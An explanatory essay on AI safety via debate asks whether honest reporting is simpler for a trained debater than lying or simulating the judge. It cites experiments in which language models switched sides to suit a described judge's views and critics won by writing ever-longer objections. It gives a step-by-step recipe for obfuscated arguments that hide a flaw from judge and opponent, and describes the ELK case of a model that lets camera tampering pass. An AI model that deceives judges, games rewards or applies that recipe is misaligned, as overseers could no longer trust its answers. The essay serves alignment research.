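# Is honest reporting the simplest policy for an AI debater to learn?

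## Debate, candidate policies and description length

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards the system that convinces the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped this training would lead systems to give honest answers on subjects far beyond what the judge could work out alone.

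Part of the case for expecting honest debaters is the intuition that reporting a belief seems to take fewer instructions than working out the belief and then inventing a persuasive falsehood, and that learning processes may tend towards simpler policies. The opposing worry is that a system could instead learn to predict what the judge will accept, which would also take few instructions and might win more debates.

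### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Each debater chooses which answer to defend, and both may defend the same one.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. It stays short because it follows only one of the many lines of argument that bear on the choice.

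A mathematical case shows why a false answer might be hard to defend. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a billion, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also split her total into a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and Bob, who knows the true counts, points to it. They repeat this with the half Bob chose, and after about thirty halvings they are disputing a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues generalise this into a theorem that, with perfect play, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which covers the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs. They offer the theorem as an analogy for debates in ordinary language, where terms are vague and judges are people.

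Debate training uses self-play, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with a language model at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model played both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker judge model, kept fixed during training, voted eight times on whether Alice was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

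### A claim about the game and a claim about learning

Irving and colleagues base the method on the central claim that, in debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This claim is about which strategies win when both sides play well, so its truth does not depend on whether anyone trains a debater.

Their own experiment tests only the game claim. A classifier tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and with randomly chosen pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When two players chose the pixels in turn, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit named in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The players were search programs that looked ahead through 10,000 simulated continuations before each move, and the researchers had fixed who would lie, so no network learned to be honest or dishonest. Honesty did less well in debates between people on harder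 material. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had human experts argue over physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Dishonest debaters evaded questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The free-form debates remained unreliable even with able judges who spent about an hour on them, so the team changed the rules.

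The claim at issue is that training will find the honest way of playing first, or will prefer it to other ways that score equally well. Irving and colleagues treat what training finds separately from which strategies are in equilibrium. They write that if lying is harder than refuting lies, one can hope that both debaters tell the truth at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. They list as a separate hope that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step, can reach such a state. In a failure they think might occur, both debaters learn honesty and, with no lies left to refute, forget how to refute them. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving wrote that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements.

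*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division in drafting the argument that a developer might one day make for the safety of a debate-trained system. The developer would have to show that training has reached an approximate equilibrium and, separately, that the system is mostly honest in any such equilibrium. Either could hold without the other. Training could get stuck on a worse strategy even if honesty is the winning one, and it could produce honest debaters even if dishonest ones can sometimes win, provided honesty is much easier to learn.

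Christiano describes this hope, for plain question-answering rather than debate, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. The hope is that a model trained on questions people can answer reliably would naturally learn to report honestly, because there is a simple translation from its representation of the world into language. He reports that many of the machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect something like this to work. He is less sure because of the rival policies he describes in the post.

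### Three policies and one question

A *policy* is the rule by which a trained model produces its next statement from the question and the debate so far. Here, saying that a model *believes* something means only that it contains the information and uses it in its work, as a trading system might buy a stock because it has inferred that a merger is coming.

Suppose a model is debating whether the supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight, and knows that it was a commercial flight. The judge wrongly thinks that supersonic airliners never entered service, and so finds a test flight much more plausible. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) built its experiments around judges with false beliefs like this one.

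The *honest reporter* translates the model's beliefs into language. It answers that the flight was commercial and uses its remaining statements to persuade the judge. Christiano calls this the intended policy, and the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, calls it the direct translator. An honest reporter can still be wrong, because it also reports the model's mistaken beliefs. Buhl and colleagues instead count a system as honest when its answers are correct.

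The *belief-first liar* also first works out that the flight was commercial. It then considers whether that answer would win, concludes that this judge will resist it, and answers that it was a test flight. It must then supply a supporting story, perhaps that the crash proved such aircraft unworkable, and defend it against an opponent who may know the truth.

The *judge simulator* predicts which answer the judge will accept and gives it. This policy also answers that it was a test flight, but without using the model's own belief about the crash, which may be stored elsewhere in the network. It is similar to Christiano's instrumental policy, which answers well only because good answers earn a low training loss, and to what the Alignment Research Center calls the human simulator.

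The liar and the simulator give the same answer here, so a debate transcript would not reveal which one produced it. If the judge had known about the Concorde, all three policies would have said that the flight was commercial. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* makes a similar point with an imagined diamond in a guarded vault, where a simulator and a translator agree unless what people observe differs from what happened.

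A judge simulator need not repeat the judge's first opinion, because its reward depends on the verdict after the other side has spoken. If rebuttals reliably corrected judges, telling the truth would be the simulator's safest policy. Carro and colleagues measured how often debate corrects judges. Copies of one strong language model defended opposite statements, in three short turns each, before human judges whose starting beliefs had been recorded. The share of judges choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one answer, the share did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Opposition therefore helped, but about two in five judges still chose the false statement after the debate. The researchers assigned the sides and trained no models, so the results show the incentive a debater would face but not how a trained debater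 would respond to it.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

Simplicity can be measured by *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify an object in some fixed language. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives the example of a sequence of 10,000 binary digits. If the sequence is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, a one-line program can print it. If it records tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. A policy's description length, written *L*, is the length of the shortest program that takes in the question and the debate so far and outputs the policy's next statement.

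The three policies will share most of that program, since each has to draw on a large store of knowledge about the world and about people. The shared part cancels when one length is subtracted from another, so the dispute is over the remainder, which may be a tiny fraction of the whole.

Which of two policies is simpler can depend on the language used to describe them. Grünwald explains that the shortest programs for the same object in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, which does not grow with the object. The constant is negligible for very long objects, but if two policies differ by a few thousand bits, it could be larger than that difference and reverse their ranking. A claim that honesty is simpler is therefore incomplete without a specified language. For a neural network, the relevant language is determined by what its architecture and training make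 easy to express.

A *simplicity prior* gives a policy of length *L* bits a weight proportional to 2^(−*L*) before training. The quantity 2^(−*L*) is the chance of writing a particular *L*-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a policy ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on this idea in the 1960s. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the full formula, a sum over every program that could have produced the observed data, which no computer can evaluate exactly.

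Data then revise the prior. By Bayes's rule, the weight of a policy after training is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probability that it gave to the training answers. Vitányi and Li work through the step that follows in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*: take logarithms and reverse the signs, and the product becomes a sum of two costs in bits, one for the policy and one for its errors. A policy that gives probability one half to the answer that training rewards pays one bit on that question; a policy that gives it 99% pays about 0.015 bits. With *n* training questions and an average loss of *l* bits per question, the errors cost *n* × *l* altogether. The selection rule is therefore that training favours the policy with the lowest

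*L* + *n* × *l*

The rule counts the length *L* once and the loss *l* on every question. Suppose policy A is 100 bits shorter than policy B. If their losses are equal, the rule favours A by a factor of 2^100 however long training lasts. If B's loss is 0.01 bits lower per question, the rule favours them equally after 10,000 questions and favours B from then on.

The rule is exact for an idealised Bayesian learner, which starts from the simplicity prior and weighs every possible program against the data. It is only an analogy for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that debate uses. Reinforcement learning is based on rewards rather than the probability of a correct answer, so *l* has to stand for how far a policy falls short of the available reward. It also changes an existing network a little at a time and can strengthen only the behaviour that the network happens to try.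 Buhl and colleagues list ways this can go wrong: training may settle in a local minimum, where every small change makes matters worse, or a model may avoid trying a rewarding strategy so that training will not reinforce it. In debate, the opponent is learning too, so a statement that wins at one point in training may lose later, and there is no fixed set of data on which to compute *l*. The rule is still useful for bookkeeping, because applying it requires stating how many bits of simplicity are being claimed and how much evidence they are weighed against. Whether real networks favour short programs at all is an empirical question.

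### Where the reward does not decide

If lies always lost, dishonest policies would lose reward on every contested question, and with enough questions *n* × *l* would outweigh any difference in *L*. Simplicity becomes important when honest and dishonest play earn equal or nearly equal reward.

The honest reporter and the judge simulator say the same thing and collect the same reward on every question where the judge already knows the answer, or where the debate reliably leads the judge to it. Careful trainers will choose many such questions, because they trust the labels. In ordinary debate formats, a dishonest player can also force a draw with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training with the critic's length capped at 150 words or fewer raised peak accuracy on unseen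 problems to 74.7%, against 72.6% for training with the judge alone, and kept the judge reliable for longer. In early runs without the cap, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, and they think that fooling the judge is "probably the default result" when nothing restrains the players. Their accuracy figures measure whether the final answers were right, so they don't show whether the model was reporting its beliefs or anticipating a judge who was mostly right.

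When two policies fit the training data equally well, the learning process's tendency to learn one kind rather than another is its *inductive bias*. Under the selection rule, that tendency is the difference in *L*. Which policy it learns matters later, on questions that nobody checked during training. Christiano's example in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* is a system that can predict from video of recent days that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. Asked about Alice, an honest reporter would mention the blackmail, but a judge simulator would answer as a person who had seen nothing wrong would, even though it could have earned full marks on every training question.

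## The case that honesty is shorter than persuasive lying

Once a debater has worked out that the Concorde flight was commercial, it can state and defend that answer. A debater that intends to lie has more to do before it speaks. The intuition that honesty is the simpler policy comes from this comparison, which compares the honest reporter only with the belief-first liar.

### The argument in five steps

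1. Both policies contain the same model of the world, which they use to work out what happened.
2. Both contain the same translator, which connects the model's internal concepts with human language. The liar needs it too, because a debater can't know that "it was a test flight" is false without knowing what the sentence means.
3. The liar also contains a falsehood picker, which judges when the truth would lose and chooses something else to say.
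4. The liar also contains a persuasion module, which builds a supporting story for the falsehood and defends it against the opponent.
5. The honest reporter is therefore one part of the liar, and the liar is longer by the length of the picker and the persuasion module.

Step 5 needs some care, because a policy's description length is the length of its shortest program. Adding modules to the honest reporter gives one program for the liar, but a differently organised program might be shorter. Starting from the liar's shortest program avoids this problem. By definition, that program works out the true answer before deciding what to do with it. If we cut the program at that point and add an instruction to output the result, the remaining program answers honestly. It is at most a few bits longer than the liar's, since the only addition is an instruction saying where to cut. So no belief-first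 liar can be much shorter than an honest answerer. The argument leaves open how much longer the liar is, which depends on how much code the cut removes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the translator takes 10,000 bits, the falsehood picker 2,000 and the persuasion module 5,000. Both policies need the same world model, so it drops out of the comparison. Beyond that, the honest reporter needs only the translator, for 10,000 bits, while the liar needs all three parts, for 17,000. The simplicity prior therefore gives the honest reporter 2^7,000 times the liar's weight. These figures are not estimates for any real network, but they illustrate how the total changes when a premise does.

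### Who has held something like it

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano draws on about seven years of conversations to describe the optimists among machine-learning researchers. The simple translation they hope for is close to step 2, so they are in effect guessing that the translator is short. Their hope doesn't involve steps 3 and 4, because the training Christiano describes has no opponent and no debate to win. The rival he describes in most detail resembles the judge simulator and has no falsehood picker to add to its length. A researcher could therefore share this optimism about question-answering without having a view on whether honesty is shorter than lying in a debate.

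Christiano also reports that many alignment researchers are very sceptical of the whole project. He differs from them mainly over method, because he wants to find the simplest case where honest behaviour is hard to get before concluding that the problem itself is hard.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, came closer to the debate version in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In his game, a player who persuades the judge that the opponent's last statement was wrong scores one point, and the opponent loses two. A player who concedes loses nothing. Demski designed these payoffs so that a player caught in a lie would rather concede than lie again. By his rough estimate, they push debaters towards honesty only if lying is more than twice as hard as telling the truth. Since some lies are easier than others, the easiest lie would have to be more than twice as hard as the hardest true refutation.

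A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that if a dishonest player can always find another convincing reply, nothing in the game separates honest from dishonest play. Demski agreed and added a note that he would prefer to assume only that convincing dishonest replies are harder to find during training, even if they always exist. He supposed that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing reply to any claim, true or false, but that honest replies might still be much easier to find.

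Demski then gave the best case he could for this position. Suppose both debaters are consistently honest. A small change towards lying produces a clumsy liar, who loses, so training reverses the change. To win by lying, a debater would have to "invent the whole art of lying in one gradient descent step." He wrote that spelling out the argument had somewhat reduced his confidence in debate, partly because it needs assumptions about training that would be hard to gain confidence in.

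His suggestion is about how training reaches a policy, whereas the five steps are about the length of the final policy. Training can build a long program if each added piece raises the reward, and it can miss a short one if no partial version is useful. The two arguments agree if the liar's additional code is long and worthless until complete. The invented liar above meets this condition as long as the honest debater has no persuasion module, because a debater that can choose falsehoods but not defend them will lose. If honest debaters learn to persuade anyway, they already have most of the skills needed for lying and only have to learn when to use them on a falsehood.

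### Honest debaters also have to persuade

The first count gave the honest reporter no persuasion module. That would be reasonable for a system that only answers questions, but a debater has an opponent. To win in the vacation example, Alice needs to know more than that Alaska is the better choice. She also has to see that the judge will be drawn to Bali and that the passport is the point most likely to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues hoped for debaters that tell the truth "in the most convincing manner possible," and they recognised that playing debate may take more model capacity than knowing the answer directly.

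To persuade the Concorde judge, an honest debater also has to work out which of the judge's beliefs to attack, find evidence the judge will accept, and answer whatever the other side says about it. So it needs much the same knowledge of people as a liar does.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that honest debaters could face a heavy burden. An expert often knows an answer through concepts and instincts built up over many examples, so even an honest debater may have to give an argument quite unlike the reasoning that led to the answer, either justifying those instincts to the judge or doing without them. They sketched honest arguments about two physics puzzles as trees, in which each claim rests on the claims below it. Each tree already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in. In a sketch about icebergs, the honest side would probably have lost if the judge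 had examined one particular claim, because its author had not thought enough about which supporting quotations would be available.

If both policies need the 5,000-bit persuasion module, the honest reporter takes 15,000 bits and the liar still takes 17,000. The difference falls from 7,000 bits to 2,000, the length of the falsehood picker.

The liar might need a larger persuasion module than the honest debater. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people tell a judge about a hidden photograph. Alice truthfully says that a spot is a cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed that the picture shows a dog, replies that the spot is a blade of grass, and Alice points out that grass would also show green above or below it. Each lie commits Bob to another, and he has to fit them all to facts he did not choose. But this mostly adds computation on each question, and a short program can do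 a lot of computation.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether language models argue better for what they believe. They used 145 questions with no agreed answer, many of them moral dilemmas. To establish what a model believed, they asked it each question five times, took the most common answer, and kept only questions on which every model gave the same answer after rewording. Four models then debated one another in three turns each, with a weaker model as judge. All four had higher Elo ratings (calculated from wins and losses, as in chess) when they defended their own view.

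This appears to support the claim that a liar has to do more to persuade the judge, but the judge's prior beliefs could also explain it. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of repeated trials, regardless of which models were debating and which side each took. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge and the debaters tend to hold the same views, as language models trained on similar text may well do, a debater defending its own view would win more often without arguing any better.

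A separate comparison partly avoided this problem. Another model read pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's own view and one against it, without knowing which was which. It preferred the arguments against the debater's view, rated them clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence. The researchers note that these models could defend positions they did not hold without any special training in dishonesty. This suggests that whatever makes a language model persuasive works for either side, so it seems fair to count the persuasion module once for each policy.

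### Assigned sides and chosen sides

The remaining head start is the 2,000-bit picker, which the liar needs because it must decide for itself when to lie and what to say. In many debate experiments, including the one on handwritten digits, the researchers make that decision. For games between people, Irving and colleagues recommended assigning sides at random, since both players might be inclined to be honest. In the simultaneous debates run by Carro and colleagues, every model argued both sides of each question.

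Where the rules assign the sides, an instruction such as "defend the side you are given" replaces the picker. If that instruction takes 100 bits, the policy that follows it takes 15,100 bits, so the honest reporter, at 15,000, is now only 100 bits shorter. The honest reporter also scores much worse. On a question with two possible answers, random assignment gives it the false side in half the rounds, and in those rounds it can only admit that it does not believe its side, and lose. If each such round loses it one bit under the selection rule, 200 rounds are enough to cancel its 100-bit advantage.

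A policy that defends any side it receives is not exactly lying, because the judge knows that the rules assigned the sides, just as a jury knows that a defence lawyer would have argued for acquittal either way. But training under these rules does not reward the model for reporting its beliefs, and the results are little guide to how it would answer a direct question later. Bob's role as critic in the Google DeepMind training raises a similar difficulty, because Bob would have received little reward for admitting that a correct solution was correct.

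The original proposal avoids this by letting the debaters choose their answers, so an honest reporter can take part in every round. Irving and colleagues valued this freedom partly because the training would then not explicitly reward anyone for deceiving the judge.

*Open consultancy*, by Fabien Roger, examines how an AI system's incentives change when it can choose which answer to argue for. In consultancy, a single system argues for an answer before a judge, with no opponent. The usual version assigns the answer at random. In Roger's open version, the system chooses the answer, and its reward is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. If the truth is easier to argue for and the system knows this, even a system that wants to deceive its trainers will get the most reward by arguing for the truth.

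Roger also shows that letting a system choose which answer to defend can help when judges are unreliable. Suppose the correct answer is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any particular argument is mostly noise. A debate between fixed sides would then pick the correct answer only about half the time. A system that chooses its answer and cannot predict the noise does best by always choosing the correct one, because it is more convincing on average. The example assumes that placing the two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either is. One reader objected that comparing arguments is the main point of debate, and Roger accepted that, with very capable systems, open consultancy would probably do worse than debate.

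Another reader replied that debate training should work the same way, with the reward for winning training the part of the policy that chooses the answer, so that the model learns to choose whatever it expects to be most convincing. Roger agreed. This removes the disadvantage the honest reporter has when sides are assigned, but it also rewards a good picker. "Argue for what I believe" and "argue for what will convince" lead to the same choice when the truth is more convincing. When a falsehood is more convincing, the picker gains reward that offsets its extra bits, at a rate that depends on how often this happens.

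Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described a judge whose outlook clashed with a model's own view, then asked the model which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution was given a judge who was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Models frequently switched to the side that such a judge would favour. With no description of the judge, they rarely moved away from their own view.

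An opponent did not reliably discourage switching. Two of the four models, both from OpenAI, switched more often when they were going to face an opponent than when they would argue alone, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often. The questions had no settled answers, so defending the other side was milder than denying a known fact. Still, a description of the judge was enough to change the models' choice, even though they had received no debate training for the experiment. A language model might therefore need much less than 2,000 bits for a falsehood picker.

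### Obfuscated arguments

The picker might be long because most falsehoods are easy to expose, and finding one that could survive an able opponent seems to take skill. But while running debates between people in 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often avoid this requirement by building an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find.

They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be the product of smaller numbers, although nobody has found its factors. An honest debater says that the number has factors and offers a proof that a standard test for this is reliable. A dishonest debater says that it has none, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but cannot say which without knowing something about the factors.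 The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof contains a mistake in some step that is hard to find.

Barnes and Christiano did not think that this case would defeat debate. A judge could probably learn that finding factors is far harder than checking a proof about a test, and so treat a failure to find a mistake as stronger evidence for the proof than for the dishonest argument. They were more troubled by the physics puzzles they had used with human debaters. As far as they could tell, a debater could build a dishonest argument of this kind for every one of them, and the results looked much like honest arguments, which can also be long and can also fail because of one bad step. Any step the judge checks will be correct in an honest argument and almost always correct in a dishonest one.

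The recipe for building these arguments is short. The debater starts with the answer it must defend and picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both of those statements the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many useful false assumptions that the false answer follows easily.

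A formal example shows why the opponent can't reliably identify the false claim. To argue for a false conclusion F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and that neither side can settle. It then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Together, these claims imply F. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. The opponent knows that exactly one claim is false but has no better than an even chance of picking it.

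The debater now defends each claim with two more, using new statements B and C that are also 50% likely to be true. The pair supporting A is "if B then A" and "if (if B then A) then A". The pair supporting "if A then F" has the same form, with C in place of B. Exactly one of the four new claims is false:

| Claim | False only when |
|---|---|
| If B then A | A is false and B is true |
| If (if B then A) then A | A is false and B is false |
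| If C then (if A then F) | A is true and C is true |
| If (if C then (if A then F)) then (if A then F) | A is true and C is false |

Each row has a probability of one in four. The debater can split the claims again as often as it likes. After ten splits, there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false. An opponent that must choose which branch to pursue guesses at every split, so it has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the false claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the general point that the opponent can do no better than random guessing against such an argument.

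The bit count stays low because the argument grows much faster than the instructions for making it. The recipe applies one step over and over, like the short program that prints 0001 thousands of times. It needs a supply of relevant statements that are about 50% likely, but a model's existing knowledge of the world includes many questions on which it is undecided. Finding suitable ones takes computation but few additional bits. The debater also doesn't need to know where its own argument fails.

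In the invented figures, the picker takes 2,000 bits. If most of those bits are for finding falsehoods that would stand up to attack, the recipe makes them unnecessary, because with it almost any plausible falsehood will do. If choosing one then takes 200 bits and the recipe takes 600 (roughly sixty English words at ten bits a word), the liar's total is 15,800 bits. The honest reporter's head start is then 800 bits, about a ninth of the original figure.

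The recipe fails if the honest debater can persuade the judge that the argument is of a suspicious kind. A reader commenting on the post suggested a further debate on that question. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may rest on a feel for physics problems that is hard to justify to a judge, and that debate probably works badly for knowledge gained by finding patterns in data. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw, so the argument has to be fairly small, or robust enough that its conclusion would be wrong only if it contained many errors.

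Newer protocols try to stop liars from using this tactic. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a problem into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability, which it can do without knowing where the flaw is. The prover then uses the probabilities to decide which subclaim to debate next. The protocol rules out some correct arguments whose conclusions change a great deal when these probabilities change slightly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents another protocol with stronger worst-case guarantees, under which a debater's best strategy remains the best whatever its opponent does.

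If a protocol like these worked with real debaters, the recipe would stop working, and a liar would again need a long picker to find falsehoods that survive. The honest reporter would also have to do more, because its case would need to be in a form that suits the protocol. The guarantees, like the original PSPACE theorem, describe what happens when debaters play well, but not what they learn. For that reason, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

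### How large the head start could be

All the figures so far are for a network that builds the modules from nothing, but debate training is likely to start from a language model that has already read a vast amount of human argument, including many lies. A better description language for such a model might be instructions addressed to it. The honest policy would be "work out the true answer and argue for it", which is nine words. The liar's would be "work out the true answer, and if another would win more easily, argue for that instead", which is sixteen. The liar's instruction is still longer, as expected from the nesting argument, but only by seven words, or about 70 bits.

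This estimate is very rough, because a model may follow such an instruction only loosely, and changing its weights by training may not take the same number of bits as changing its behaviour with a prompt. Still, it shows how much the result depends on where training starts. A head start of 70 bits gives the honest reporter 2^70 times the liar's prior weight, which would be enough to favour honesty if the two earned exactly the same reward. But overturning it would take only a hundredth as much evidence as overturning a head start of 7,000 bits, so the liar could overtake by earning only slightly more than the honest reporter over a modest number of debates.

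If the debater can choose its answer, the honest reporter is still shorter than the belief-first liar, because the liar has to do everything the honest reporter does and then decide whether to say something else. The nesting argument does not show whether the difference is a few dozen bits or thousands. It also gives no reason to expect the honest reporter to be shorter than the judge simulator. The judge simulator does not work out the true answer before making a statement, so cutting its program short would not leave an honest reporter.

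## Why predicting the judge may be as short as reporting beliefs

On the Concorde question, a judge simulator would work in three stages. Its world model processes the question and represents, in some internal form, that the flight was commercial. The program then predicts how this judge would react to each possible answer, and finally it outputs the answer with the best predicted reaction. If we cut this program after the first stage, as the nesting argument cut the liar's, we get an internal state of the network rather than a statement in a human language, and if we cut it after the second, we get a forecast about the judge. Either way, we would have to add a translator to get an honest reporter, and the translator may be the longest part of an honest policy.

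Neither policy contains the other, so comparing their lengths means estimating the size of the parts they don't share. Most arguments about those sizes come from work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report things it knows that people cannot see.

### The diamond in the SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The system uses a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera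 so that it keeps showing a diamond, and the predicted footage would look perfect. But to predict this footage correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account.

To question the predictor directly, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. They train it on sequences in which a weak AI system operates the vault, because people can follow these from the footage and the actions and confidently answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They hope the reporter will then answer honestly about sequences that people cannot follow.

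To work out what the reporter might learn instead, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, and a rule for the probability of each variable's values given the variables it depends on. Anyone who observes some of the variables can use the net to infer the rest. In the example, the people's net has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net may instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

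The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and checks which of the human options covers that location, so it gives the answer that people should believe. The *human simulator* infers what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage, and ignores everything else the predictor has worked out.

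People answered every training question correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. (If people had sometimes been wrong, the simulator would copy their mistakes and score better.) But if a robber takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing an untouched pedestal, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there. If training had produced the simulator, the search would again favour action sequences that fool the people watching, because the simulator would approve them.

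This can happen even if the simulator isn't trying to fool anyone. It answers about as well as a person could from the same evidence, but the problem is that the model had better evidence and didn't use it. In a debate, the judge takes the place of the people watching the footage, the debaters' statements take the place of the footage, and the model's knowledge of the question corresponds to the predictor's internal variables.

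### A pointer against a dictionary

Christiano had earlier given illustrative lengths for the two policies. Both need the same world model, which he supposes takes a trillion bits. The honest policy needs another 10,000 bits to translate the world model's contents into honest answers, and the simulator needs only another 1,000 to predict a human's answer. The simulator is therefore 9,000 bits shorter. That is less than one part in a hundred million of either program's length, but the simplicity prior gives the simulator 2^9,000 times the honest policy's weight.

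He chose a small figure for the simulator because people are part of the world. A world model that predicts events well must also predict what people do, including how they answer questions and what ends up in a set of training data. The simulator needs only a pointer to that part of the model. The honest policy needs something more like a dictionary that connects every word to the model's internal concepts, and many of these connections follow no general rule. For example, nothing about aircraft implies that "commercial flight" covers a charter full of tourists but not a test flight. On this account the honest policy is wasteful, since it spells out what words mean when the world model already contains that information in its model of people.

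*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives a similar reason for concern. A model that already has to predict people can reuse that machinery to get a low loss, but it may have to build new machinery to put its own thoughts into words. The pointer to the prediction machinery may be especially short in a large language model, because the model started out by learning to predict text that people had written, so what a person would say next is close to its ordinary output. Christiano and colleagues think such models may become harder to understand as they improve. In that case, it would be less and less clear whether the models were explaining their own beliefs or only predicting what a human would say.

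A reader commenting on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that the small figure might understate how complex prediction is. Most questions have many correct answers that differ in wording, and to guess which one a particular person would write, a model needs a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. But if training rewards an exact match, the honest policy has the same difficulty, because it also has to produce the exact sentence the person wrote. Christiano replied that training could instead penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. Debate already works roughly this way. The judge compares two cases and picks a winner, so neither policy has to match anyone's wording.

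### Can an honest policy reuse the model of people?

Christiano's figures assume that the honest policy has to write its dictionary from scratch. If the world model already contains people who understand the language, the honest policy might be able to look up the words there. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the problem with Christiano, formalized this possibility in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*.

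Hubinger considers models that work in three steps. The first step is the world model, which turns the input into a set of basic statements in an internal language. The second deduces further statements from them, and the third uses the results to answer a question in English. He compares two models, M+ and M−, which differ only in the third step:

- M+ ends with f+, the *honest embedding*. It converts the question into the internal language, finds the answer among the deduced statements, and converts that answer back into English.
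- M− ends with f−, the *mimicry embedding*. It looks among the deduced statements for one about what a human would say in response to the question, and outputs that reply.

To answer whether the Concorde was on a commercial flight, f+ has to find the internal statement that corresponds to those words. The mimicry embedding represents the question as a string of characters put to a person. It doesn't have to encode what the characters mean, because the person inside the world model interprets them.

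Write *C*(f+ | *W*) for the number of bits needed to specify f+ when the world model *W* is already available, and *C*(f− | *W*) for the same quantity for f−. Both models fit the training data perfectly and they share their first two steps. So the honest model is at least as probable as the mimic exactly when

*C*(f+ | *W*) ≤ *C*(f− | *W*)

Without *W*, f+ is much longer than f−, because it contains a map between two whole languages. Hubinger asks whether having *W* saves f+ all of those extra bits. With Christiano's figures, f+ would have to save 9,000 of its 10,000 bits to be as short as f−. If it saved 8,000, it would still be 1,000 bits longer, and the mimic would still be 2^1,000 times as likely under the prior.

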